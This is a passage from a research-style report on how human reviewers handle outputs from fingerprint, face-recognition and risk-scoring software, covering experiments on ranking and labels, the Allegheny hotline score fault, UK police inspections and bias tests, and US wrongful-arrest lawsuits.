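An automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS) also returns a ranked list, usually with a score beside each candidate. *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (Dror and Wertheim, 2011) examined whether the ranking influences examiners. Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) later published the research in a journal as *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*.

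The experiment was unusually realistic because the researchers put test cases into the normal work of 23 qualified examiners, who did not know they were taking part. Each examiner received 160 marks of medium or low quality, each with a list of 10 or 20 candidate prints, and had to reach a conclusion on every candidate. About half the lists contained the matching print, which the researchers placed at the top, near the top, near the bottom or at the bottom.

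Examiners failed to identify 27 per cent of the matching prints, either ruling them out or calling the comparison inconclusive. A print's position in the list had no significant effect on this share, which was about 26 per cent at both the top and the bottom.

Examiners spent more time on a matching print at the top of the list than on the same print lower down. They also made more errors in quick comparisons, particularly when the matching print was not at the top. Dror and Wertheim measured these times but did not control them, so they could not establish that haste caused the errors.

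False identifications were rare. The researchers counted 49, or 12 after excluding lists in which an examiner had marked more than one print as the match, probably by clicking the wrong button. Those 12 made up about 0.02 per cent of all comparisons, or roughly one for every 300 lists. The database held only about 3,000 people's prints, so a search of millions could produce more errors. Dror and Wertheim cite a mistaken identification in the Madrid bombing investigation, where a search of tens of millions of prints found a remarkably similar one.

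Most of the false identifications were of candidates in the top two places. The ranking could have caused this, but the software also puts the most similar prints first, and those are easier to mistake for a match. Dror and Wertheim reject similarity as the explanation because some of these errors occurred even though the true match was further down the list. Their argument isn't conclusive, since a close resemblance could mislead an examiner whether or not the true match was also on the list.

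In a further experiment with new prints, the researchers shuffled some of the lists so that rank was unrelated to similarity, which should have helped separate the effects of the two. False identifications again clustered near the top, but there were only 31, too few to analyse whether the clustering was as strong in the shuffled lists as in the others.

The candidates' scores seemed to matter less than their order. When the researchers artificially widened the gaps between scores, examiners did not miss significantly more or fewer matches. Scores may still affect attention, because examiners in another experiment spent longer on candidates with higher scores.

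### A verdict on the screen

Some systems also show a verdict. Howard and colleagues tested how seeing one affects people's own judgement. Their 376 participants were paid volunteers from Maryland, not professionals. Each volunteer judged 12 difficult pairs of faces. Some saw no labels, while others saw "same person" or "different people" beside each pair, presented as the decision of a computer or of another person. For each pair, half of the volunteers who saw labels were shown one label and the rest were shown the opposite, so half the labels were wrong.

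| Label | Two photographs of one person: answered "same" | Photographs of different people: answered "same" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% |

Volunteers could still tell faces apart about as well as before, but the labels changed how much resemblance they required to answer "same". More volunteers distrusted other people's ability to identify faces than distrusted a computer's, yet a label had almost the same effect whether it came from a person or a computer.

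Howard and colleagues report that the labels did not change average accuracy, but this is because half the labels were wrong. By their figures, accuracy rose from 75 per cent without labels to 77.5 per cent with a correct label, and fell to 70.5 per cent with a wrong one.

At these rates, human review would make a good algorithm's results much worse. If an algorithm gave 1,000 verdicts and 50 were wrong, the volunteers would correct about 35 of the errors but overrule about 214 correct verdicts, leaving about 229 errors. Trained examiners would presumably do better, and the researchers had deliberately chosen difficult pairs. Even so, a police force should measure whether a human check reduces errors before counting it as a safeguard.

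Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that an algorithm's verdict influenced people more when the faces wore masks, which hide much of the evidence people would otherwise use. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025) links greater reliance on automation to time pressure. It also describes an earlier experiment in which people followed on-screen labels despite instructions to ignore them, so reminding people to use their own judgement may not be enough.

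Showing people the system's verdict can still be worthwhile. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024) reports that automated face recognition helps people spot rare mismatches, which they tend to overlook, but can also bias them.

### Courses compared with measured ability

An agency worried about its reviewers' accuracy will probably send them on a course. Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019), in *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, reviewed the materials of eleven courses, nine of them from police, border, passport and security agencies in four countries. All eleven taught facial anatomy and feature-by-feature comparison, but only two mentioned error rates.

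The researchers tested four of the courses by measuring accuracy before and after the training. Two one-hour online courses did not improve the accuracy of 60 students compared with 30 others who took a course on workplace safety. A half-day course did not help 204 staff of an Australian government agency either. Yet 93 per cent of those staff believed they had improved, as did 31 per cent of a control group that took a course on conflict resolution.

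After a three-day course for British police, the 32 trainees improved on a standard test with clear photographs, reaching 93 per cent. But on images typical of their casework, such as a custody photograph beside a poor still from a security camera, they scored 72 per cent after the course, compared with 71 per cent for untrained students. Towler and colleagues suggest that poor images may not contain enough detail for comparing features to help.

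People may still be able to learn the work despite these results. Facial examiners receive longer training and years of mentoring, which the study did not test. Towler and colleagues mention evidence that less able people improve after working on comparisons with more able ones. But a certificate from a short course is little evidence of whether its holder can match faces.

Choosing people by measured ability looks more promising because individuals differ widely, and those differences persist from one test to another. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (2023) gave the candidate-list test to seven super-recognisers, people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces. They scored 76 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for examiners and 46 per cent for students. The gap between super-recognisers and examiners could easily be due to chance, but both groups clearly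 outperformed the students.

A selection test should resemble the job and include enough pairs to limit the effect of luck. On a test of 20 pairs, luck typically moves the score of someone who is right 80 per cent of the time by about 9 percentage points, so a manager could easily choose the wrong person. The test should also measure how people express confidence, as well as how accurate they are. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, found that super-recognisers' ratings clustered at the confident ends of the scale, whereas examiners used all of it. An investigator who receives a very confident opinion needs to know whether the person who gave it ever gives less confident ones.

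### Combining people and algorithms

*Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) is the largest comparison of these groups. Participants rated difficult pairs of photographs from −3 (different people) to +3 (same person). All except the students had three months to complete the task and could work as they would on a real case. The researchers also tested four algorithms, dating from 2015 to 2017, on the same pairs.

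Accuracy in the table is the chance of rating a same-person pair above a different-person pair, so guessing gives 0.5 and 1 is perfect.

| Group | Number | Median accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 |
| Facial reviewers | 30 | 0.87 |
| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 |
| 2015 algorithm | 1 | 0.68 |
| Best 2017 algorithm | 1 | 0.96 |

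Reviewers did well here, unlike in the passport study, perhaps because they had months instead of 18 seconds and compared pairs instead of searching lists. The two studies also drew their reviewers from different organisations. Individual scores varied widely around the medians, and at least one examiner did worse than the median student. About a third of the examiners beat the best algorithm.

Phillips and colleagues then combined judgements by averaging them. With four examiners, the median reached 1.0. One examiner averaged with the best algorithm also reached 1.0, which was better than two examiners averaged with each other. Averaging an examiner with the weak 2015 algorithm didn't improve the result. Current algorithms are probably better than those of 2017, so an examiner may now have less to add, but we can't tell from this experiment how much less.

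NIST, the American standards institute that took part in the research, said that trained people performed best with a computer as a partner. The examiners gave their ratings without seeing the algorithm's score, and the researchers averaged the two afterwards, so "partner" is misleading if it suggests that the examiners and the algorithm worked together. Averaging works because people and algorithms make different mistakes, which partly cancel out.

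Howard and colleagues' volunteers saw the verdict before judging for themselves and moved towards it, so their mistakes became more like those of its source. The results of the two studies are therefore compatible, and they suggest that it is better to collect separate judgements and combine them than to ask someone to approve a verdict already on the screen.

### Hiding the ranking and the earlier result

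Fingerprint examiners can keep their judgements separate simply by recording the features of the crime-scene mark before seeing any candidate print. Otherwise it is tempting to "find" the clear print's features in the smudged mark. Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim, in *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability*, found that examiners were more likely to call a mark suitable for comparison when a print from someone else was beside it, even if the mark was very poor. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (2023) describes a service that already requires examiners to work in this order.

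The same service is considering whether to remove the scores and shuffle the candidate list. Shuffling may not help. In one of Dror and Wertheim's experiments, examiners missed more matches when the lists were shuffled, and in another shuffling made no significant difference. A good ranking indicates which candidates are most likely to match, and an examiner with limited time should probably spend more of it on those. Dror and Wertheim thought it was too early to recommend a best practice from their results.

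A service could test shuffling on its own lists by inserting known matches, which White and colleagues also suggest as a way to measure errors at work. If shuffling reduced false identifications but increased misses, managers would have to decide which error mattered more. They might hide the rank for a print that could send someone to prison, accepting a few missed matches, but show it in a search for a missing child.

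The evidence for hiding an earlier examiner's result is stronger. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17 per cent of their own past judgements after being told that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (2025) describes another in which examiners who were told that an earlier evaluation had wrongly found a match often abandoned a match they had once declared themselves.

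Howard and colleagues' figures give a rough estimate of how many more errors get through when a second reviewer knows the first one's answer. Without labels, volunteers wrongly accepted 19 per cent of pairs showing different people. If two such reviewers worked separately and their errors were unrelated, both would accept about 3.6 per cent of these pairs. If the second reviewer knew that the first had said "same", the figure would be about 4.8 per cent, a third higher. Both figures are probably too low, because a close look-alike is likely to deceive both reviewers, even when the second doesn't know the first one's answer.

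Blinding fails if colleagues only pass on cases in which they have found a match, because the second examiner then knows the result without being told. The service has to mix in cases that ended without a match. For a face search, the second examiner should receive the whole list of candidates instead of the one chosen face, and should be free to pick somebody else or nobody.

### What the detective can add

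A detective usually receives one name, after the software and its operator have declared a match. Comparing the two photographs again adds little. The fingerprint examiners in Phillips and colleagues' study had extensive forensic training in another field, but their median accuracy with faces was only 0.76. The detective also knows about the declared match, which may influence the comparison. A witness who later picks the same man from a line-up may be responding to the resemblance that put him on the candidate list.

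The detective can ask the operator how many candidates the software returned, whether any of the others looked plausible, and whether a second person chose the same face without knowing the first result. The detective can also ask how the operator scored on a test with images as poor as the one in the case. Good answers would make the match more credible, but to corroborate it the detective needs evidence that does not depend on the man's face, such as his phone's location or a fingerprint at the scene.

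## Field data, inspections and surveys of investigators at work

The strongest evidence that people with no training in machine learning can catch a model's errors at work comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline workers listen to reports of suspected abuse or neglect and decide whether the county should investigate. From August 2016 a computer gave them a risk score for most calls, and a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) uses the county's records to examine what the workers did when the scores were wrong.

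### Wrong scores at a child-protection hotline

The scores come from two models fitted to calls from 2010 to 2014. One estimates how likely a child is to be removed from the home, and the other how likely someone is to call about the child again. Both use official records on everyone involved, including their dealings with welfare services and the courts. A program turns each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and shows the worker the highest score for any child in the case. If the removal score is 18 or more, the screen also shows a "mandatory" flag, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the call without an investigation.

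The program looked up the facts about a family when the call came in. A faulty database query sometimes returned zero instead of the true value, so the model could receive a blank history for a family that had a long one. Other inputs differed for reasons that were not errors, such as the county later identifying someone else as the perpetrator.

De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores from corrected inputs and compared them with those the workers had seen. The two scores were usually equal or close. The researchers left out calls that the law requires the county to investigate and calls about families already under investigation, because workers had no choice in those cases, which left 11,802 calls.

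The workers took some notice of the tool. The share of calls they sent for investigation stayed at about 45 per cent after it arrived, probably because the county investigates as many as its staff can handle. But they chose different calls, sending 71 per cent of those with a corrected removal score of 18 or more, up from 58 per cent.

They also departed from the scores, and did so more often when the scores were wrong.

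| What the worker saw | Corrected score | Share sent for investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory flag | All flagged calls | 66% |
| Mandatory flag | Too low for a flag | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | Higher than shown | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | Same or lower | About 30% |

Workers did best when the score was too low. They investigated calls that should have carried a mandatory flag about equally often whatever the screen showed, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. They were worse at discounting inflated scores, and the researchers found a clear effect only among the highest scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study in which judges in Maryland showed a different pattern. Human errors had made some sentencing recommendations too harsh or too lenient. The judges tended to discount the harsh ones but were more likely to follow lenient ones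 for violent offences.

The visits that followed suggest that the hotline workers were doing more than being cautious. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, but for only 15 per cent of the others.

### Good decisions without finding the fault

De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute much of this success to the workers' access to the original records. The workers had heard the caller, and they could open the county's files, which still contained the facts the faulty query had turned into zeros. A worker who saw only the score could not have known that the family had a history.

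The workers may not have realised the scores were wrong, since someone who ignored the screen and read the files would also have investigated more of the families with underestimated scores. The researchers could not reproduce the fault for calls made before the tool existed, so the study has no control group of people who judged the same kind of case without seeing a wrong score.

The rise from 58 to 71 per cent shows that workers did not ignore the tool altogether, but the displayed scores alone do not easily explain it. If workers investigated these calls equally often whether the displayed score was high or low, something else must have contributed. Perhaps the tool made them read the files more carefully in general. Or there may have been too few badly wrong scores to show a difference.

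The corrected score is also only an estimate. A call that should have scored 17 may well deserve an investigation, so the 57 per cent in the table is not an error rate. The social workers may have relied on the same records, so their later decisions are not a perfect check either.

Nobody on the hotline seems to have diagnosed the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have found it if the screen had shown the model's inputs, since a zero beside "previous referrals" would look odd to someone holding a thick file. But they add that workers might instead have trusted the summary and stopped opening files. Workers could often tell when a family needed a visit, but judging whether the tool was working is a different skill.

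The evidence comes from one county, which chose to disclose the fault. The researchers say that such faults are common but rarely disclosed, so workers in places that conceal them may handle them less well.

### Police officers who took a match for evidence

British police have more mixed results. In November 2026, His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS), which inspects police forces in England and Wales, published a report on retrospective face recognition, in which police search stored photographs. According to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*, inspectors visited seven forces and the National Crime Agency in March and April.

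Under police rules, a match is intelligence, meaning a lead to follow up. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), once an operator has confirmed a match, the investigating officer must review it and look for other evidence before acting.

Some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence. Inspectors found a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on the software, "which led to inappropriate investigative action", as LBC quotes the report. UA.News' *Police inspectorate warns of risk of wrongful arrests due to facial recognition*, which relays the Guardian's coverage, reports that officers submitted blurred photographs and pictures with several faces in them. Officers can see that a photograph is blurred without technical knowledge, but they may not know how much the blur affects the search.

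The campaign group Big Brother Watch reads the report as finding that some officers treated the software's scores as entirely accurate. The Metropolitan Police say the score indicates how similar two faces are. So a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90 per cent chance that the photographs show the same person.

Experienced investigators generally understood the technology's limits and the need to corroborate a match, but less experienced ones often did not. HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* links this to uneven training and support. Less experienced investigators were also more likely to request a search, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. The heaviest users may therefore be those who understand the results least, although junior officers may also handle more cases with footage but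 no suspect.

These findings are not enough to calculate how often officers act on an uncorroborated match. British police request more than 300,000 searches a year, and the inspectors found that forces often lacked the information to judge how well they used the technology. "A small number" of bad cases could mean that they are rare or that forces rarely record them.

American evidence has a similar gap. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn’t with the biometrics* summarises a Washington Post investigation of 75 police departments that use face recognition. Forty of them shared records of cases that led to arrests, and 23 of those had kept enough detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. Fifteen of the 23 had arrested people without any independent evidence. The practice was therefore widespread among departments with detailed records,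 but the count doesn't measure how often each department did it.

### Who checks the searches

National rules require police forces to audit 1 per cent of their search records. LBC reports the results from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates policing across the country.

| Result | Number of forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the required number | 2 |
| Audited more than required | 10 |
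| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Had an auditor who could not access the database | 2 |
| Sent an incomplete return or none | 22 |

The figures add up to 43, the number of police forces in England and Wales. Only 12 showed that they had done enough. Some of the 22 may have carried out the audit without reporting it, but the national body could not tell.

Even a force that follows the rule may learn little from its audit. Biometric Update reports that several forces made fewer than 1,000 requests in a year, so each would have to audit ten records at most. If all ten were in order, up to about 26 per cent of a force's searches could still have a problem, by the same reasoning as for short trials without errors. A force with 25,000 requests would audit 250, and if it found no problems, the limit would fall to about 1.2 per cent. A fixed percentage is therefore the weakest check on the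 forces that use the software least, whose staff probably also have the least practice.

### A survey with few replies

At the same time as the inspectors' report, the Home Office published a survey of people licensed to use the Police National Database. According to Biometric Update, about a third of respondents were wrong or unsure about whether a face match meets the legal requirement for identification evidence (it does not), and nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on face recognition in the past year.

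The second result is consistent with the Home Office's earlier statement that all database users receive training. A user may have taken a course several years ago, or taken one last spring and forgotten it. Either way, they may not have learned of recent changes.

Only 779 people replied, or 13 per cent of those eligible. If they had been a random sample, the share who were wrong or unsure would be accurate to within about 3 percentage points. But people chose whether to answer, and the survey provides no information about the 87 per cent who did not. The share of all users who were wrong or unsure could be anywhere from about 4 per cent, if everyone who did not reply knew the rule, to about 91 per cent, if none of them did. Both extremes are absurd, but they show that almost all the uncertainty comes from who replied.

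It is hard to tell which way the replies are biased. People interested in face recognition may be more likely both to answer a survey about it and to know the rule, in which case the true share of users who don't know it is higher than a third. But officers who feel poorly trained may have replied in order to complain. Some respondents may also have guessed correctly or looked the answer up.

The survey covered people who run searches, but most detectives only receive the results. Detectives may well know less, because training and guidance are aimed mainly at those who run searches. Even an officer who knows the rule and answers correctly on a questionnaire may skip the further enquiries when a match looks convincing.

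### Error rates that a user cannot see

An operator who knew every rule could still be unaware of a serious fault in the search software. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested Cognitec's algorithm, which is used to search the national database. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets) and a test database of about 180,000 custody photographs with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women.

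The testers ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches, but it also returns candidates for people who are not in the database. Raising the threshold removes wrong candidates, but also some right ones.

| Threshold | Right person found, per 1,000 searches for people in the database | Only wrong people returned, per 1,000 searches for people not in it |
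|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 919 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 974 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 990 | 27 |
| 0.75 | 995 | 131 |
| 0.70 | 998 | 326 |

The averages combine groups with very different error rates. At a threshold of 0.80, the software returned a wrong candidate in 0.04 per cent of searches for white people who were not in the database, compared with 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. The rate was 9.9 per cent for Black women and 0.4 per cent for Black men. Searches for people under 42 also returned a wrong candidate more often than searches for older people.

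These differences affect how reliable a match is. Suppose police make 1,000 searches for Black women with this test database, and half of the women are in it. The software finds the right woman about 497 times. In about 50 of the other searches it returns only wrong women, so about one in eleven of the searches that return anyone list only wrong women. In 1,000 such searches for white people, it finds the right person about 494 times and is expected to return only wrong people less than once. That last estimate is very uncertain because the testers saw so few errors for white people, but the contrast with Black women is far too large to be due to chance.

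An operator cannot see any of this from one list of candidates, because both lists show a face that resembles the person sought, with a score above the threshold. An operator would not easily learn it from experience either, because operators, unlike the testers, usually don't know which people are missing from the database. When a search for a burglar produces an innocent lookalike and the enquiry fails, the operator may never hear about it.

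The test was easier for the software than real police searches in two ways. The photographs were mostly clear, unlike many from security cameras, and the police search about 19 million photographs, roughly a hundred times as many as the laboratory did. If the number of false candidates rose in proportion, a search at a threshold of 0.80 would return nearly three on average. This is only a rough guide, because the real database does not contain equal numbers from each group.

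The laboratory did not publish the threshold that police used. But the Home Office says the software found the right person in over 99 per cent of the test searches at that threshold, which corresponds to a value of about 0.80 or lower. A supplier or ministry that quotes only the 99 per cent figure leaves out the false candidates, which increased twelvefold when the threshold was lowered from 0.80 to 0.70, while the share of people found hardly changed.

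### A threshold raised and then lowered

Police leaders first learned of these differences in September 2024, according to the online magazine DESIblitz. The police then raised the threshold, which reduced both false candidates and correct matches. Biometric Update reports that the National Police Chiefs' Council told chief constables about the change in November 2024 and lowered the threshold later that month after feedback from forces.

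*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that forces had complained about getting fewer potential suspects. The number of potential suspects is a poor measure of how well a search works because it includes the wrong ones. An officer notices when a search that used to produce names now produces none, but doesn't notice when an innocent person drops off the list, because nobody had marked that person as innocent. User feedback will therefore tend to favour a lower match threshold even when a higher one is better.

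The forces still had reason to complain about lost matches. In the laboratory's test, moving from 0.80 to 0.90 would have lost about 71 correct matches in every 1,000 searches for people in the database, and prevented about 27 false results in every 1,000 searches for people who were not. A threshold of 0.85 would have lost only 16 correct matches and prevented about 25 of the false results, which seems a much better trade-off. Blurred photographs tend to get lower scores, so the losses would probably be larger in real cases. The laboratory says police may need to adjust the threshold to the quality of their images.

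Raising the threshold also affects groups differently. At 0.90, the software found 98 per cent of the Asian people in the database, 91 per cent of the white people and 87 per cent of the Black people. The laboratory calculated who would appear as the top wrong candidate if the people police searched for had the same demographic mix as the people they arrest. Without a threshold, 10 per cent of those candidates were Black men and 47 per cent were white men. With a threshold of 0.70, the shares were 16 and 29 per cent, although there were far fewer wrong candidates from every group. Someone has to decide which of these effects matters most, and a detective cannot do that while looking at a single match.

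When the Home Office published the results in December 2025, it said it had bought a new algorithm and was confident that existing training and visual checks protected the public from the bias. The laboratory had not tested those checks. The passport experiment by White and colleagues gives reason for doubt, since the reviewers were right about only half of the candidate lists. Inspectors later found that some officers didn't corroborate matches, which further weakens the Home Office's argument.

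HMICFRS could not establish with certainty whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. The APCC, the association of elected police and crime commissioners, said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design". Many forces keep poor records of their searches, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that there were none.

### What auditors and reviewers can find

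The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the United Kingdom's data-protection regulator, has audited police use of face recognition since 2025. The ICO's *Facial recognition in policing*, written after five audits, reports that forces generally had a documented legal basis for using the technology but still needed to make significant improvements. Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations* reports 107 recommendations, of which forces accepted 93 in full and 14 in part.

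The regulator rated West Yorkshire Police "reasonable" for retrospective searches and Greater Manchester Police only "limited". Greater Manchester had no policy for using the national database and had not defined staff roles. It had searched the database 5,290 times in 2023–24, according to Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%*.

A good rating does not mean that the software is accurate. ICO (2025) reported a high level of assurance for South Wales and Gwent, but explained that its audits concentrate on governance and the use of personal information rather than assessing the technology in detail. A force could therefore have excellent policies and a seriously biased algorithm. An investigator who hears that the regulator has approved a system should ask what the regulator examined.

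Essex Police's live cameras had produced one wrong alert in 383,356 scans. ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that the force later paused the cameras because of potential accuracy and bias risks. The earlier figure could not have ruled out these risks, because one wrong alert is too few to compare error rates between groups.

In Scotland, reviewers found a fault in the stored photographs that searches are run against. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* (2025) covers 4,006 searches by Police Scotland in 2023–24. About 2 per cent, or roughly 80, produced a match. One reason for the low rate was that a sizeable portion of the custody photographs taken between 2019 and 2024 could not be searched. Computer Weekly reports that a software problem had saved them at too small a size, and further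 compression had made them worse.

The 2 per cent cannot be compared directly with the 99 per cent from the laboratory, because many of the people Police Scotland searched for may never have had a custody photograph taken. Because of the fault, an officer who got no match could reasonably have concluded that the person had no record when the photograph was there but the software could not read it.

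HMICS, the inspectorate for Scotland, had expected this kind of trouble. Its earlier *Audit and assurance review of the use of the facial search functionality* used "facial search" instead of "facial recognition" because the stored images lacked the necessary resolution. A detective could have discovered the problem with a known-answer trial, by searching for a few people whose custody photographs were definitely in the database.

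### Why the hotline workers did better

These findings do not fairly show that hotline workers are more careful than detectives. De-Arteaga and colleagues measured thousands of decisions, most of them about scores that were nearly right, while the police inspectors looked for weaknesses and reported some bad cases. An inspector visiting the hotline could also have found workers who followed an incorrect flag. Still, differences between the two jobs would make errors easier to catch in Allegheny County.

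The most important difference is probably the information people already have. A hotline worker has heard the caller before weighing the score and can open the family's file in moments. A detective who receives a face match has a name, two photographs and perhaps nothing else to connect that person with the crime. Independent evidence often exists, but the detective has to go and get it, and can act on the match without it.

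Rejecting an output also has different consequences for hotline workers and detectives. The county could investigate only a limited number of families, so a worker who closed one doubtful call freed time for another. A detective with no other suspect may have to close the case after rejecting the match. Both have the authority to disregard the software, but the detective has a stronger incentive to believe it. Hotline workers also needed a supervisor's approval to close a flagged call, which made it harder to overrule the tool, but they still closed about a third of those calls.

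De-Arteaga and colleagues point to another possible reason. Research on people who follow machines too readily has mostly studied diagnosis, where the task is to find a fact, such as a fault in an aircraft. Research on people who distrust algorithms has mostly studied forecasts, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. A face match concerns a fact, while a child-welfare score is a forecast that people expect to be wrong sometimes, so a detective may be more inclined to treat the match as settled.

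Experience probably also helped. The hotline workers had learned to read the county's records before the score existed, and the police investigators who understood that a match needs corroboration were the experienced ones. But years of service don't improve every skill. White and colleagues found that longer-serving passport staff were no better at comparing faces. Knowing how to build a case without the software may be more useful than long practice with it.

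None of these explanations has been tested separately, and the hotline researchers could not change one feature while holding the others constant. The researchers also ask whether workers hired after the tool arrived would do as well, because those workers would never have had to make the decision without a score. Police forces have the same problem with recruits who have always been able to search for a face. A force could give new investigators practice cases with no match and see whether they can still work out what evidence they need.

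## Case reports of wrong outputs that investigators acted on

The British inspectors described officers' over-reliance on face matches only in general terms. American lawsuits give far more detail, including the dates of phone calls and the wording of emails. Most of it comes from people suing the police, and the police dispute some of it.

### A "93 per cent match" in Florida

Late on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. Police eventually arrested Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away. The *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in court for Dillon by the American Civil Liberties Union and other lawyers, gives his side of how he came to be arrested.

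An officer used his phone to photograph a computer screen showing the restaurant's security footage. In the photographs, the man's face is partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. The lead investigator sent pictures to other agencies, and Dillon's lawyers believe they were these photographs. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a face search and replied on 15 December. The investigator's notes record the result as "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon.

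The lawyers believe the sergeant did not mention how many other candidates the search had returned or how they had scored. They found no sign that the investigator asked. The investigator phoned Dillon the same day and, as Dillon remembers it, said he was convinced Dillon was the man in the footage. Dillon answered that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. According to the complaint, the investigator never recorded this call in the case file.

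In January, the restaurant's manager picked Dillon's photograph out of six and wrote that she was completely sure. But she had also told the investigator that the culprit was a regular customer she had seen several times before. Dillon lived 300 miles away, so her two statements were unlikely both to be true. The investigator relied on her choice of photograph and left her statement about the regular customer out of his warrant application.

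Those visits were the best lead in the case. Older footage might have shown the man's face more clearly. He had not ordered at the counter, so he probably ordered online or through an app, which could have left a phone number, an email address or a payment record. Dillon's lawyers believe the police never asked for any of these.

The police did check whether automatic cameras had read the number plates of Dillon's two vehicles anywhere in the county that day, the day before or the day after, and found no matches. This is weak evidence by itself, because such cameras don't cover every road and Dillon could have borrowed a car. If the cameras had a 60 per cent chance of recording a visiting car, finding no match divides the odds that he drove there in his own car by 2.5. But together with the distance and the regular visits, the lack of a match was a good reason to ask Dillon for phone or bank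 records.

The investigator instead did nothing more for six months, according to the complaint, and then applied for a warrant. The application cited the 93 per cent figure and the manager's choice, but not the plate search, Dillon's denial or where he lived. A judge signed the warrant, and a deputy arrested Dillon on 26 August 2024. He spent the night in jail, and prosecutors dropped the charges in October.

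Jacksonville Beach police responded that the State Attorney's Office, the local prosecutor, alone decides whether a warrant request goes forward. T.K. Waters, the sheriff whose office ran the search, said that if an officer offered him a face-recognition hit as grounds for arrest, "I would probably kick you out of my office". The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs a face database used across Florida, said that results are never "matches" and that the officer had been wrong to rely on one. Waters's office declined to comment on Dillon's later lawsuit, according to Action News Jax's *Southwest Florida man sues Jacksonville police after AI-error leads to arrest*.

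Jacksonville Beach police already had a written rule that search results were "strictly investigative leads". The rule required officers to act on the agency's "own identity determination" but did not define that phrase. The ACLU points out that an officer could reasonably think a photo line-up was enough.

### What a similarity score measures

Face-search software turns each photograph into a list of numbers and calculates a similarity score from how close two lists are. One system may display this score as a percentage and another as a number up to 1,000. A score of 93 per cent means that the two photographs' lists are very close, not that there is a 93 per cent chance that the photographs show the same person.

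To convert a score into a probability, an investigator would need to know how often two photographs of the same person score that high, how often the most similar stranger in the database does, and how likely the culprit is to be in the database.

The National Physical Laboratory's figures for British police software, which uses a different algorithm, show how much this last point matters. At a threshold of 0.80, the software found the right person in 990 of every 1,000 searches for people in the database, and wrongly returned someone in 27 of every 1,000 searches for people who were not. If nine in ten of the people police search for are in the database, about 1 in 330 of the searches that return anyone will list only wrong people. If one in ten are in the database, about one in five will. The scores would look the same to the officer in both situations.

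Florida's shared database holds driving-licence photographs as well as mugshots, and it had more than 38.5 million images in 2022. A culprit from Florida is therefore quite likely to be in it, but so are many lookalikes. A picture taken in bad light may resemble a stranger's photograph more closely than the culprit's own.

Police sometimes describe a facial recognition score in a way that makes it easy to mistake for the probability that the match is correct. Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case* quotes the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office calling the score "a probability rating of how similar the patterns are". The software calculates the similarity, so the uncertainty is about whose face is in the footage, not how similar the patterns are. The same statement correctly warns that image quality and the angle of the face can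 alter the score.

Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* reports sworn testimony from a former security officer at a casino in Reno, Nevada. He said staff received up to a dozen false alerts a day with 100 per cent similarity, some showing people who looked nothing alike. He thought about half of all alerts were wrong, while the casino's security director put the figure at around 10 per cent. The account of false alerts at 100 per cent is one man's recollection in a lawsuit, but even one such alert would show that the score is not the probability of a correct match.

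The lawsuit concerns Jason Killinger, whom Reno police arrested after the casino's system matched him, with a perfect score, to a man the casino had banned. Killinger had a driving licence in his own name, but the arresting officer suggested that an employee of the licensing agency might have conspired to supply it. A detective later watched video of the banned man, saw that he was not Killinger, and found no evidence of a conspiracy. Someone who believes a perfect score has to explain away any evidence against it, even a genuine identity document.

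### Two witnesses who agreed with the software

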